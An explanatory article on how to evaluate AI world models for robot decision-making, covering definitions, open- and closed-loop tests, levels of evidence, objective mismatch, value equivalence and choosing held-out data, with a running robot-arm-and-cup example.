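# Evaluating AI World Models by Their Predictive Success Across Many Tasks

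## What a world model is and what testing one involves

A world model is a machine-learning model that predicts what happens next in an environment, often given an agent's actions. The environment may be a table in front of a robot arm, a road, a video game or a patient under treatment. Engineers build world models because real trials are slow, costly or dangerous, and a program can use a model to compare many possible actions before anyone carries one out. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world and try out actions on them before acting. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture brought the idea into reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, in 1990 by combining model learning, planning and acting in a single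 loop.

A world model for a robot arm reaching for a cup must predict, from a camera image and the motor commands about to go to the arm, whether the gripper will lift the cup, miss it or knock it over. To test the model, someone compares its predictions with what happens to the cup on reaches that were not used to build the model. The tester must then determine whether the predictions are good enough for a particular use, such as choosing the better of two reaches.

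### Four kinds of model under one name

Researchers do not agree on what a world model is. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, presents both NVIDIA's definition, which centres on systems that generate video, and the work of Danijar Hafner and colleagues, whose models predict compact internal representations and take actions as input. A later survey, *World Models* (2026), still finds no universally accepted definition. Four kinds of system are called world models, and each would handle the cup differently.

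Action-conditioned simulators take a starting scene and a sequence of actions, and generate what follows. Given the image of the cup and the motor commands, such a model produces a short video of the reach. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) separates models that receive all the controls in advance, such as the robot model IRASim, from interactive ones that accept new controls while they run. Google's Genie 4, a current interactive model, generates explorable scenes that respond to the user. According to TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible*, these scenes stay coherent for only a few minutes, and objects in them sometimes change or vanish.

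Text-conditioned video generators make videos from a written description, sometimes with an image as well. If a user types "a robot arm lifts a cup", the model generates a video of that. The prompt already states the outcome, so a video that follows it is no evidence that the model could have predicted when the arm would miss the cup.

Other models predict an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a scene, instead of an image. The embedding may represent the cup's position but leave out the reflection on its glaze. Yann LeCun has made the best-known case for this design, arguing that reconstructing pixels uses a model's capacity on irrelevant visual detail. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* agrees that exact pixels should not be the goal, but defends reconstruction as a way to find what a compressed representation has lost. V-JEPA 2 learns its features by predicting masked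 parts of videos. V-JEPA 2-AC and DINO-WM add actions, so that a robot can plan with the predictions. Because these models produce no video to watch, a tester must check the embedding another way, for instance by using it to plan a reach.

Finally, a sequence model may contain a world model that nobody designed. Large language models learn to predict the next piece of text. If one correctly continues a story about a gripper closing two centimetres to the left of a cup, it may be tracking positions, or it may have learned common phrases about robots missing objects, so one correct answer doesn't show which explanation is right.

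### Do text-to-video generators count?

The dispute began in earnest with Sora, the video generator that OpenAI presented in February 2024. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) claimed that scaling up such generators was a promising path towards general-purpose simulators of the physical world. It supported this with examples rather than measurements: people and objects that often persisted after leaving the frame, a burger that kept its bite marks, and a passable imitation of Minecraft. It also acknowledged that Sora got basic interactions wrong, such as glass shattering.

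In *OpenWorldLib*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) exclude text-to-video generation from the core tasks of world models. Their definition requires perception, action-conditioned simulation and long-term memory, and they argue that a model working from text alone does not perceive its surroundings or interact with them. They grant that generating video shows some understanding of physics. The Decoder's *Researchers define what counts as a world model* places them on LeCun's side, against the "world simulator" label for OpenAI's since-discontinued Sora and similar claims by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis about the company's Veo generator.

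The company World Labs uses a broader definition. Its *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) includes text-to-video systems as "renderers", which output images for human eyes, alongside simulators, which output the state of a scene, and planners, which output actions. World Labs is just as sceptical about what renderers can do. Their output is meant to look plausible, and the company would not trust it to train a robot.

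The objection about perception in *OpenWorldLib* is weaker than the one about interaction, at least against Sora, which also accepted images and video as prompts. In the Minecraft demonstration, Sora generated the player's moves along with the scenery, so a user could not choose a move and see what it led to. The cup example has the same problem, because a sentence does not specify where the gripper closes.

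In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept two definitions of a world model. The narrow one requires a model to predict the consequences of actions, while the broad one includes any model that predicts or generates future states of the world. They argue that confusion arises when people use evidence gathered under the broad definition to support claims under the narrow one. For example, a video generator can be a world model in the broad sense without any evidence that it could guide a robot. It seems most useful to keep both definitions and specify which one a piece of evidence supports.

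Realistic video is a poor substitute for such evidence. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, use the term "visual conflation" for the mistake of assuming that a model understands physical dynamics because its videos look realistic. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which a planner generates a video of a robot arm for each candidate action and favors the action whose video ends with the arm's tip closest to a target. The more convincing of two videos leads the planner to the wrong action.

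### Observations, actions and rollouts

A little notation makes the tests easier to state. Time runs in steps, numbered t. At each step the agent receives an observation oₜ, such as a camera image, and takes an action aₜ, such as a motor command. The observation is only a partial view of the true state of the world: a camera beside the table may not show how full the cup is. The history hₜ is everything observed and done so far:

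hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

A policy, written π, is the rule or network that chooses the next action from the history. The reward rₜ is a number that scores how well things are going. For the cup, let the reward be 1 at the step when the gripper lifts it and 0 at every other step, and let the attempt end there. The value of a policy, J(π), is the total reward it collects on average, and with this reward J(π) is simply the share of attempts in which the robot lifts the cup. (Researchers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor, so that a quick success counts for more than a slow one.)

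An action-conditioned world model takes a history and a sequence of k future actions, and gives a probability distribution over what comes next:

P̂(oₜ₊₁, …, oₜ₊ₖ | hₜ, aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁)

The hat marks the model's estimate of the probabilities, not their real values. A rollout is one sequence of future steps that the model generates, each based on the steps before it. The cup may wobble and then either stand or fall, so a model can generate two different rollouts from the same start and actions, and both may be reasonable.

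*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) defines a world model as three learned parts: one for how the environment changes, one for reward and one for the range of tasks an agent is likely to face. Many video models supply only the part for how the environment changes, so a person or another system must judge whether the generated video shows, for example, a lifted cup. Researchers often use a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, as the judge. An error in the final score may therefore come from the judge rather than the world model.

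### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the actions come from a recording, and nothing in the model's rollout can change them. The tester gives the model the first image of a real reach and the commands the arm received, lets it generate a rollout, and compares the result with the real video. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests action-conditioned models of manipulation this way. Some of its recordings come from a policy that controlled a real robot and reacted to its camera images, but the test is still open-loop because the model only replays the actions the policy chose at the time.

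In a closed-loop test, the agent's policy receives the model's generated image and chooses an action, and the model generates the next image from that action. Suppose the model draws the cup one centimetre too far to the left. In an open-loop test this is only a small image error, but in a closed-loop test the policy steers towards the misplaced cup, the next image builds on the misdirected reach, and after a few steps the rollout may show a situation unlike anything in the training data. Yu and colleagues observe that many world models perform well in open-loop tests but much worse in closed-loop ones.

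The loop can also run through the real world. A robot uses the model to choose a reach, carries out the first part of it, takes a new image and plans again, so the observations correct some of the model's errors. In both versions, the agent may soon take actions that appear in no recording. The tester then has no matching video to compare frame by frame and has to compare outcomes instead, such as how often the robot lifts the cup. Open-loop tests require fewer resources and show more exactly where a prediction went wrong, which is a good reason to run them first.

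### What usually follows and what an action brings about

A model can predict recorded reaches accurately and still be useless for choosing between reaches. Suppose skilled operators have recorded 1,000 reaches, and 950 of them ended with the cup in the gripper. A model that predicts a lift every time, whatever the commands, will be right about 95% of the time on new recordings by the same operators. If the arm is then given commands that close the gripper three centimetres to the left of the cup, it will miss the cup, but the model will still predict a lift.

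Yu and colleagues express the difference in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Observational prediction concerns P(future | hₜ), what tends to follow a history in the recorded data. Interventional prediction concerns P(future | hₜ, do(aₜ, …)), what follows if someone sets the actions from outside and leaves the history as it was. Choosing an action requires the interventional prediction, because the robot has to predict the results of reaches that the operators might never have made.

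Giving the model the actions as input does not by itself solve the problem. Suppose the operators can see when a cup is full but the camera cannot, and they reach more slowly for full cups. Full cups still spill more often than the others, so slow reaches go together with spills in the recordings, and a model fitted to those recordings will predict a spill from a slow reach. Yet reaching slowly for every cup, full or empty, would reduce spills. The pattern in the data is real, but using it to choose a speed would lead to faster reaches and more spills.

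Yu and colleagues give two conditions under which recorded data can support interventional predictions. The recorded history must contain whatever influenced both the choice of action and the outcome, and the recordings must include enough examples of the actions in question. Many tabletop robot experiments meet the first condition, as do simulators that log everything. Models trained on videos of people generally do not, because the videos contain no motor commands and another learned model has to estimate them. If either condition fails, the tester must reset the scene, carry out the alternative actions and observe the results.

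*DreamTrue* (2026) measured an error of this general kind in a robot simulator. World models received 240 action sequences from four robot policies, people judged whether each generated video showed success, and the simulator supplied the true outcome. For the baseline, the line of best fit was predicted success rate = 0.919 × true success rate + 0.087. This line puts predicted success at almost 9% when the policies never succeed, while the two rates agree near 100%. The excess came from videos that showed completed tasks after failed grasps, an error that Duan and colleagues also found with a real robot. A model that relied on the usual outcome would produce this pattern, but the fitted line cannot rule out other causes.

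### Training, validation and held-out data

Developers divide their recorded reaches into three parts. They use the training data to adjust the model's parameters until its predictions fit those reaches. They use the validation data to make choices, such as when to stop training or which of ten versions to keep. They do not use the held-out test data until those choices are final. A validation score cannot replace a test score, because the version that did best on the validation reaches probably did so partly by chance. If developers repeatedly use a test set to pick a better version, it becomes validation data.

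*WorldOracle* gives an example of this division. Duan and colleagues provide 1,779 training episodes for one robot, the AgiBot G2, each about a minute long, in which it picks fruit, hangs towels, pours water and pulls drawers. They deliberately included failed or clumsy attempts, around 20% of the total, because a model trained only on successes could learn to associate every sequence of actions with a completed task. The evaluation set has 335 other episodes, some with a second robot or with human hands. Those recorded by human operators last about two minutes, and roughly 40% of the attempts in them fail. The greater length and higher failure rate are a distribution shift from the AgiBot training data, which makes it harder to score well by predicting success. The researchers supply no training episodes for human hands.

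An evaluation starts with the claim made for the model, because a model meant to choose a robot's actions needs stronger evidence than one meant to make plausible video. Yu and colleagues arrange the evidence in eight ascending levels. The tester then chooses held-out cases that could prove the claim wrong, scores the predicted outcomes against real ones, and checks whether the model ranks policies correctly and improves planning. For a sequence model, the tester also checks whether it has learned the rules of its domain. These checks should come before the tester combines results across tasks, looks for signs that the score is specific to the benchmark, and decides how far to trust the model on untested tasks.

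## Deciding which claim the test must support

Developers may want to use the same world model in several ways. A model of the cup task could make videos for people to watch, estimate how often a policy lifts the cup, or help a robot choose its next reach. It could also replace the real table while a policy trains, produce extra recordings for another learner, or supply an internal representation of the scene. Yu and colleagues distinguish these six uses and argue that no single score can show whether a model suits all of them, because each use depends on a different property of the model.

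| Use | Evidence that supports it | Weaker evidence that often replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Generating video | Realistic, physically plausible video that follows the prompt | None, since this is the right evidence |
| Evaluating policies | Agreement between the model's estimates and real trials | Image scores, or people's preference for the videos |
| Planning | More real successes when a robot chooses actions with the model | Videos of plausible plans |
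| Training policies | Real improvement after training in the model, plus tests for exploited errors | Image scores, or one final success rate |
| Producing data | Better results for another learner on the same training budget | Attractive videos |
| Learning representations | Successful planning, or tests showing that the representation tracks the state | Sharp reconstructions of the input |

Yu and colleagues call the substitutions in the right-hand column "claim/evidence mismatch." For example, generated recordings can look clean but repeat the same easy grasp, so a policy trained on them learns nothing about awkward grasps. Even uses that sound alike can need different evidence. If a model overestimates every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points, its estimates will still rank the best of five policies first, but they can't show whether that policy is reliable enough to use.

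They therefore ask developers to declare a "decision contract" before testing. It specifies the family of tasks, the kind of policy, the actions the model accepts, the number of steps it must predict and the intended use. A contract for the cup might say that the model estimates the success rates of policies that imitate human operators, from gripper-position commands, over ten-second reaches at one table. A video-quality score would be irrelevant to that claim, and a test on two-second clips would be too short.

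### Eight levels of evidence

Yu and colleagues sorted the measurements they found in published work into eight levels, from L0 to L7. Evidence at higher levels bears more directly on decisions.

| Level | Question | Typical metric | What a good score leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: visual plausibility | Does the output look like real video? | Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real videos | That the events shown would follow from the actions |
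| L1: logged-future prediction | Does the prediction match a held-out recording? | Mean squared pixel error | What would happen under other actions |
| L2: semantic alignment | Does the video show the right task, objects and scene? | A VLM judge's score for following the instruction | That contacts and forces are right |
| L3: physical plausibility | Does the video obey everyday physics and geometry? | Checks that objects persist and do not pass through each other | That this robot's commands would cause these events |
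| L4: action controllability | Does a change of action produce the correct change in outcome? | Error in the object's path under different actions from the same start | That the model predicts success or reward correctly |
| L5: reward, value and outcome | Does the model predict success accurately? | How often reaches with a predicted 70% chance of success do succeed | That it compares whole policies correctly |
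| L6: policy evaluation | Do estimates for a fixed set of policies agree with real results? | Correlation between estimated and real success rates | That the agreement holds for policies optimised inside the model |
| L7: planning and policy optimisation | Does using the model improve decisions? | Gain in real success rate | How much of the gain came from the world model |

The earlier model that predicts a lift regardless of the commands could do well at every level up to L3, provided its videos also look real, follow the instruction and obey the laws of physics. L1 is still a useful check, since a model that cannot predict recordings at all is unlikely to be useful for much else. But L1 can also penalize a reasonable prediction, such as one where a wobbling cup stays upright when it fell in the recording.

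L4 requires the tester to vary the action, and Yu and colleagues consider it a strong candidate for the minimum that a model for decisions should meet. The size of the model's response matters, as well as whether it responds at all. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) points out that some training objectives reward a model for making the futures under different actions easy to tell apart, and that a larger response always improves such a score. A model that predicts a light touch will send the cup flying would score higher than one that correctly predicts it will slide two centimetres. The paper's method compares the size of an action's effect in generated and recorded futures, and penalises effects that are too large as well as those that are too small.

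L7 gives the most direct evidence but is the hardest to interpret. Yang calls the real-world performance of an agent trained in the model the gold standard, but notes that it gives little information about why an agent failed. The reward model, the optimiser and the choice of training data all affect the result. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), a study of models that generate both actions and the futures expected from them, distinguishes failures where the candidate actions did not include a better one from failures where scoring the generated futures did not pick it out. For example, if all ten of a robot's candidate reaches miss the cup, even a perfect world model cannot help it choose a good one.

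Yu and colleagues warn against reading the numbered levels as a single scale. Moving up the levels means moving from judging videos to judging decisions, from recorded actions to chosen ones, from open-loop to closed-loop tests, and from fixed policies to optimised ones. These changes often occur together, but not always. V-JEPA 2, for instance, has no meaningful score at L0 because it generates no video, but a robot can plan with it, which is evidence at L7. A pass at one level therefore doesn't imply a pass at the levels below, and most published work covers a scattered set of levels.

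### What published work measures

Yu and colleagues applied the ladder to roughly forty works on training policies, evaluating them, turning generated videos into robot actions and producing synthetic data. These are the works most likely to claim that a model helps with decisions. They counted a work at a level if it reported at least one number that addressed that level's question.

The two most common levels were L1 and L7, and many works reported only those two. For example, WoVR, a world model for training robot policies by reinforcement learning, reports image and video scores (L1) and the final success rate (L7). If the policy improves, these results don't show whether the model responded correctly to actions or predicted success accurately. About a dozen works tested policy ranking (L6), and nearly all of them were built to evaluate policies.

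Essentially none of the papers reported an exploitability gap, meaning how far the model overestimates plans or policies that were optimised against it. The closest were WHALE, which tested the quality of a model's uncertainty estimates, and Kinema4D, which compared predicted with real success for fixed rollouts, but neither measured the gap. The omission matters because an optimiser selects the actions with the highest predicted value, and some of those predictions are high only because the model is wrong. Good average accuracy therefore does little to prevent overestimates for the selected actions.

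These counts come from the tables of metrics in the June 2026 survey, not from an audit of every appendix, so they may miss a few works at some levels. But the counting rule is generous, since one number is enough to place a work at a level. Strict counting is therefore unlikely to explain the shortage of evidence between L1 and L7.

### Objective mismatch

Researchers had identified the gap between predicting well and deciding well before video world models became common. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, described it for agents that first learn a model of their environment and then use it to choose actions. Such an agent solves two separate optimisation problems:

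Training: choose the model's parameters θ to maximise Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a)

Control: choose the actions to maximise the expected total reward

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and s′ is the state that actually followed. The training sum, called the log-likelihood, is high when the model gave high probability to what happened next. It does not include reward, so training penalizes an error about the cup's position as much as an equally large error about the far corner of the table.

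Lambert and colleagues tested whether models that predict better also produce better control on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run. For 1,000 models on the first task and 2,400 on the second, they compared the model's log-likelihood with the average reward a controller earned using it over ten trials. On recordings of expert behaviour, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward, though with wide scatter. On data covering the full range of states, they found no clear trend. In one set of pole-balancing runs, reward peaked and then fell while validation error was still slowly improving, so choosing the model with the best validation score would have produced a worse controller.

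The researchers then took one pole-balancing model and searched for small changes to its last layer, which holds about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. Reward fell from 176 to 98 while the likelihood improved slightly. The controls planned with the original and altered models were similar except at one moment, when a small difference in prediction had a large effect on the outcome. Because the researchers searched for such a model, the result proves that a model with a good likelihood can still produce a bad controller, but not that ordinary training often produces such models. The evidence on ordinary training comes from the scatter across the other models, which all came from one algorithm on two fairly simple tasks.

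One remedy is to give more weight to errors in the states where the task takes place. When Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to states near the best known path, the agent learned to balance a pole from less data. But performance declined when the training points lay too close to that path, because a real controller strays from it and the model must also be accurate in nearby states. The method also requires someone to know the best path in advance. A test that scores only the states along an ideal reach would have the same two problems.

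In a later survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) grouped the proposed solutions into several families. The problem has since reappeared in video models. *VAMPO* (2026) describes how video diffusion models, which generate video by gradually removing noise, learn to maximise an approximation of likelihood that may be insensitive to small errors in pose, contact and position, the errors that decide whether a gripper holds a cup. Besides its single robot-arm example, *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* tested simulated physics and tabletop pushing, including real videos. Video quality did not identify the decisions with low regret, which is the shortfall against the best available action. The paper traces planning failures to errors in the model and to training data that rarely cover the actions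 being compared, and standard training for convincing video controls neither.

### Value equivalence

Objective mismatch shows that some errors matter more than others, but not which ones. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) used a calculation called the Bellman update to define precisely which errors matter for agents that plan by estimating values.

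Start with a function v that assigns a number to every state, as a guess at how much reward is still to come from there. The Bellman update for a policy π replaces each state's number with the average reward π earns on its next step, plus the average of v over the states it may reach, with later rewards discounted:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

E is the average over the actions π may take and the states that may follow, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to 1. Repeating the update from any starting guess leads to the true value of π in every state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. An agent that plans with only those policies and functions would make the same plan with either model.

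Suppose a centred reach lifts the cup 80% of the time, leaves it standing 15% of the time and knocks it over 5% of the time. A model predicts 80%, 5% and 15% for these outcomes. Let v be 1 for a lifted cup and 0 otherwise, and ignore the immediate reward and the discount. The update is then 0.80 both in reality and in the model, so the two are equivalent for this policy and this function, even though the model's probability of knocking the cup over is three times the real one.

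The equivalence fails if we add a function that also gives a knocked-over cup −1, because the value is then 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 in reality but 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65 in the model. Adding a policy instead requires the model to predict the results of different actions. If the new policy reaches three centimetres to the left, the model must predict the results of that reach correctly, which the centred policy did not require.

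Adding a policy or function to the test can only rule models out. Grimm and colleagues calculated how quickly this happens in an environment with finitely many states |S| and actions |A| and known rewards. With m policies and k functions, none of which can be built by combining the others, the models that remain equivalent to reality have at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) free dimensions. For example, with 10 states and 4 actions, 360 dimensions are free before any test. Two policies and five functions leave at most 300, and four policies and ten functions leave none, so only the perfect model passes.

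Success across many tasks is demanding for the same reason, since a new task can bring new policies and new values. If the only task were to lift the cup, a model could largely ignore how full it is, but pouring from the cup depends on this. The number of tasks is still a poor guide to how much they require of a model. Adding a function that is a weighted sum of functions already in the set rules out no further models. Similarly, ten slight variations on lifting a cup may require less of a model than one task that involves pouring.

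The 2020 paper also shows that training for likelihood can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when one of the same size exists. This can happen when a model is too simple to represent everything, because the model with the highest likelihood is then a compromise across all policies and functions. The researchers compared training for likelihood with training for value equivalence on small tasks, such as moving between four rooms and catching a falling object. Agents that planned with value-equivalent models did better, especially when the models had little capacity.

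*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) refines this idea by requiring a model to match the real environment only on the value of each policy in a chosen set, rather than on the update of every possible function. Even when the set includes all policies, many different models can pass, and planning with any of them yields a policy that is optimal in the real environment. These models may be wrong about anything that does not affect value, such as the background of an image. But if the set omits the only optimal policy, a model may be wrong about that policy, and planning may settle on a worse one. A model that passes a test on a fixed set of policies may therefore still be wrong about a policy that a planner finds outside the set.

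These results concern exact agreement in every state under a stated reward, but a tester sees only a sample of states, and many current models come with no reward. Yu and colleagues therefore treat value equivalence as an analogy rather than a formal standard for models such as V-JEPA 2.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot can try two reaches. In the first, the gripper closes to the left of the cup and misses. In the second, it is centred and lifts the cup. Models A and B each predict the final camera image for both reaches. Each image has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1.

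Model A draws the table, the arm and the light perfectly but always puts the cup in the gripper. For the first reach, 100 pixels that should show the cup show the table, and 100 that should show the background show the cup. If each of these 200 pixels is wrong by 0.5, the mean squared error is 200 × 0.5² / 10,000 = 0.005 for the first reach, and it is zero for the second. Model B puts the cup in the right place both times but makes every pixel too bright by 0.1, so its error is 0.1² = 0.01 for each reach.

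| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average pixel error | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| Outcomes predicted correctly | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Chance that a planner picks the successful reach | 50% | 100% |

Model A has a quarter of Model B's pixel error, but it predicts that both reaches will lift the cup, so a planner using it can only choose between them at random. If v is 1 for a lifted cup and 0 for a miss, Model B's updates match the real ones for both reaches, while Model A's match only for the centred reach. Scoring only the pixels around the cup would have exposed Model A's fault, but the tester would have had to know in advance that those pixels mattered.

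Model B's overbright images could still matter in a closed-loop test. A policy trained on normal lighting might fail to find the cup in them, and so perform worse in the model than it would in reality. Evaluating policies with Model B therefore requires evidence at L6 as well as the model's correct predictions here.

### When video is the product

For a company that sells video, Model A may well be the better choice. A customer who asks for a robot lifting a cup gets a cleaner picture of exactly that, and no robot will act on it. Yu and colleagues accept that visual quality, agreement with the prompt and physical plausibility are the right targets when the purpose is to generate video. (Model A would still fail a customer who asked for a miss.)

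A harder objection is that video quality might be a convenient and adequate substitute for usefulness, if better-looking models also tend to guide robots better. Yu and colleagues accept that this may be true in some domains but want developers to check each one. They cite WorldArena, a benchmark where models rank differently on video quality than on usefulness, and RoboWM-Bench, where video quality did not reliably predict whether a robot could carry out what the video showed.

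Critics could also call the position trivial, since a model for making decisions obviously needs testing on decisions. Yu and colleagues reply that the disputed part is the empirical claim that video scores can rank models differently from decision tests, sometimes in reverse order. This could be false for a particular task, and a team can check by scoring the same models both ways. If the rankings agree, the team has grounds for using the video score, which takes fewer resources, to screen later versions, at least until the models or the tasks change.

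## Choosing what to hold out

A held-out test can expose a false claim only if the tester withholds the right data. Suppose the claim in the decision contract is that the model works for any cup on one table, and the training data contain eight cups. No number of new reaches for those eight can show whether the model works for other cups, so the tester has to keep some cups out of training.

Testers can hold out eight kinds of things, listed here roughly from the weakest test to the strongest. Leakage means that information about the test cases reached the model during training or tuning, so it can score well by recall.

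| Withheld | What success shows | How leakage occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes: new reaches with familiar cups | The model can predict new attempts in a familiar setting | Clips or camera views of one reach fall on both sides of the split |
| Objects and scenes: new cups or tables | It does not depend on how particular cups or tables look | The "new" cup stands in the background of training videos |
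| Combinations: a metal mug on a glass table, after training on each separately | It can recombine what it has learned | Poor labels hide a few training reaches with that mug on that table |
| Parameter ranges: full cups, after training on half-full ones | What it learned extends beyond its data | Some training cups were fuller than their labels state |
| Action sources: reaches by another policy | It can predict the results of choices its operators did not make | Both policies learned from the same demonstrations and act alike |
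| Robot bodies: another arm or gripper | It can separate what happens to the cup from the movements of one robot | The developers started from a video model whose training data included the new robot |
| Whole environments: a setting with unfamiliar rules | It carries over general rules, or learns new ones quickly | The setting is an old one with new colours, or its rules are online |
| Later events: recordings made after training ended | It cannot be recalling these events | Someone uploads old footage with a new date |

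The order is only rough. A date split is the best protection against leakage when a developer keeps its training data secret. But next month's reaches for the same cup are no harder to predict than last month's, so a date split works best combined with another split, such as new cups filmed after training ended. Changing the robot can make the test harder for an irrelevant reason. If one arm takes joint angles and the other takes gripper positions, someone must convert the commands, and conversion errors can be mistaken for prediction errors. Replacing only the gripper avoids this.

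### Divide the recordings before cutting them

Leakage happens most easily in the weakest split, where test examples are chosen at random. Suppose developers have 1,000 ten-second recordings of a robot reaching for a cup. They cut each recording into five two-second clips and put a random 20% of the clips in the test set. The chance that the other four clips from a test clip's recording are also in the test set is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so more than 99% of test clips have at least one clip from the same recording in the training data. That training clip shows the same cup in the same light, perhaps moments before the gripper closes. A model can therefore do well on the test by memorising the recordings it was trained on.

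To prevent this, developers should assign each reach, with all its camera views, to either the training set or the held-out set before cutting it into clips. Splitting by recording session is safer, because an operator who makes twenty reaches in a row may put the cup back in almost the same place each time. Comparing embeddings across the split can then reveal near-identical clips that are not linked in the records.

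### Models that copy the nearest case

The choice of split can reverse the conclusion about a model. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators from scratch on simulated physics, so they knew which cases the training data contained. Each video showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball falling along a curve. The training sets ranged from 30,000 to 3 million videos, and the models from 22.5 million to 310 million parameters. Each model received the first three frames, enough to work out how fast the balls were moving, and generated the rest.

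The researchers located the balls in the generated frames, calculated their velocities and compared them with the simulator's:

e = (1 / N|T|) Σᵢ Σₜ |vᵢₜ − v̂ᵢₜ|

Here N is the number of balls, |T| is the number of usable frames, and vᵢₜ and v̂ᵢₜ are the generated and true velocities of ball i at time t. For constant motion, the 310-million-parameter model trained on 3 million videos had an error of 0.012 on new cases within the training range. The measuring method alone produced an error of 0.010 on the true videos, so the model was close to perfect. On balls whose speed or size lay outside the training range, the model's error was 0.427, about 36 times its error within the range. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. A model with 89.5 million parameters had an error there of 0.433 when trained on 30,000 videos, 0.328 on 300,000 and 0.358 on 3 million.

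The models did better on new combinations of objects. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, such as bars, jars and other balls, which fell and collided. Of the 70 possible combinations of four types, Kang and colleagues kept ten for testing. When they trained their largest model on 6 combinations, people judged 67% of its videos of the unseen combinations physically implausible. The share fell to 18% with 30 combinations and 10% with 60, while a standard measure of image similarity rose only from 0.943 to 0.951. Kang and colleagues conclude that the variety of combinations matters more than the number of videos. However, each combination came with 100,000 videos, so both grew tenfold and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

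In another experiment, a model trained only on very slow and very fast balls tended to make a ball moving at a middle speed slow down or speed up. When the gap in the training speeds was narrower, it handled most middle speeds correctly. In the collision videos, errors also stayed small for pairs of speeds surrounded by training cases, but were large for pairs outside that range. Withholding cups that are 30% to 40% full is therefore a much easier test for the cup robot than withholding cups over 80% full, if the training data cover the other fill levels.

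The clearest evidence of copying came from a test of colour and shape. The researchers trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it the opening frames of a red square or a blue ball. In all 1,400 test cases, the model turned the red square into a ball or the blue ball into a square. Similar tests showed that the models matched cases by colour first, then size, speed and shape.

A model that predicts whether a cup will spill could make the same kind of mistake. If every metal mug in the training data is full and every ceramic cup is empty, the model may predict spills from the cup's appearance. Splitting the data by episode would keep that coincidence in the test set and miss the error, but testing the model on an empty metal mug would reveal it.

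### What later work adds

These were small models and very simple scenes, and current video generators have far more varied training data, but the problem persists. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) cites a 2026 evaluation by Huberman and colleagues which found, as Kang and colleagues did, that larger video models still imitate the nearest training example when tested on basic mechanics outside the training range. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) reports that even state-of-the-art models frequently violate physical laws. The survey *World Models* concludes that these models capture regularities that usually accompany physical behaviour, such as objects falling downwards, without treating physical laws as constraints.

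Newer studies also look inside the models. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* recovered the internal states of video generators by running the generation process backwards from real videos. These states contained a clear signal of whether motion was physically plausible, even in models whose own videos broke the same physical laws. A model can therefore fail a held-out test even when it has the relevant information. The failure still shows that the model didn't use that information, which is enough to rule out its video as a guide for a robot.

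*Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* followed a bouncing basketball through the 50 steps in which a small model, Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, turns noise into video. At first the ball had several possible positions in each frame, but by about step 5 these had settled into one shape. The later steps may therefore be unlikely to correct a wrong path.

### Why tests need failures and unfamiliar policies

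Yu and colleagues warn that recordings reflect the habits of whoever controlled the robot, so a model can do well on them without being able to predict the results of other actions. For example, the model described earlier, which always predicts a lift, would fall from 95% to 50% accuracy on a test set where half the reaches fail.

The failures also need to vary. A gripper can close too early, miss to one side, knock the cup over or drop it while lifting. If all the failures in the test set are wide misses, a model can pass by detecting that the gripper is far from the cup. Teams that record demonstrations to train a policy often discard the failures, so a tester may have to produce them on purpose.

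Reaches by other policies matter because the model's users will want to compare policies that did not exist when it was trained. A half-trained policy makes mistakes, such as hesitating above the cup, that a skilled operator never makes. *WorldOracle* includes some policy-generated reaches, but a new policy may behave much like the ones that produced the training data, so the tester should check how far its commands differ from those in that data.

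The clearest way to compare commands is to reset the same scene each time and change nothing else. The scene can come from the training data, as long as the commands are new and the tester reports the result as a test of actions. A failure then can't be due to unfamiliar objects.

### WorldTest and AutumnBench

If a test withholds a whole environment, the agent needs a chance to learn the rules before it can predict what will happen there. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-part test called WorldTest. An agent first explores an unfamiliar environment with no reward, and can return to the starting state at any time and choose when to stop. It then enters a modified version of the environment with a stated goal, and is scored only on its behaviour there. Because the score depends only on behaviour, testers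 can compare people with any kind of AI system without inspecting how each represents what it has learned.

The researchers write the step from exploration to test as a function:

τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H)

M is the environment the agent explored, and ξ is the particular question, such as which part of an image to hide. M′ is the modified environment, R is the scoring rule, and H is the number of steps. The agent receives the type of question before it explores, but not ξ, so it cannot prepare for only one answer.

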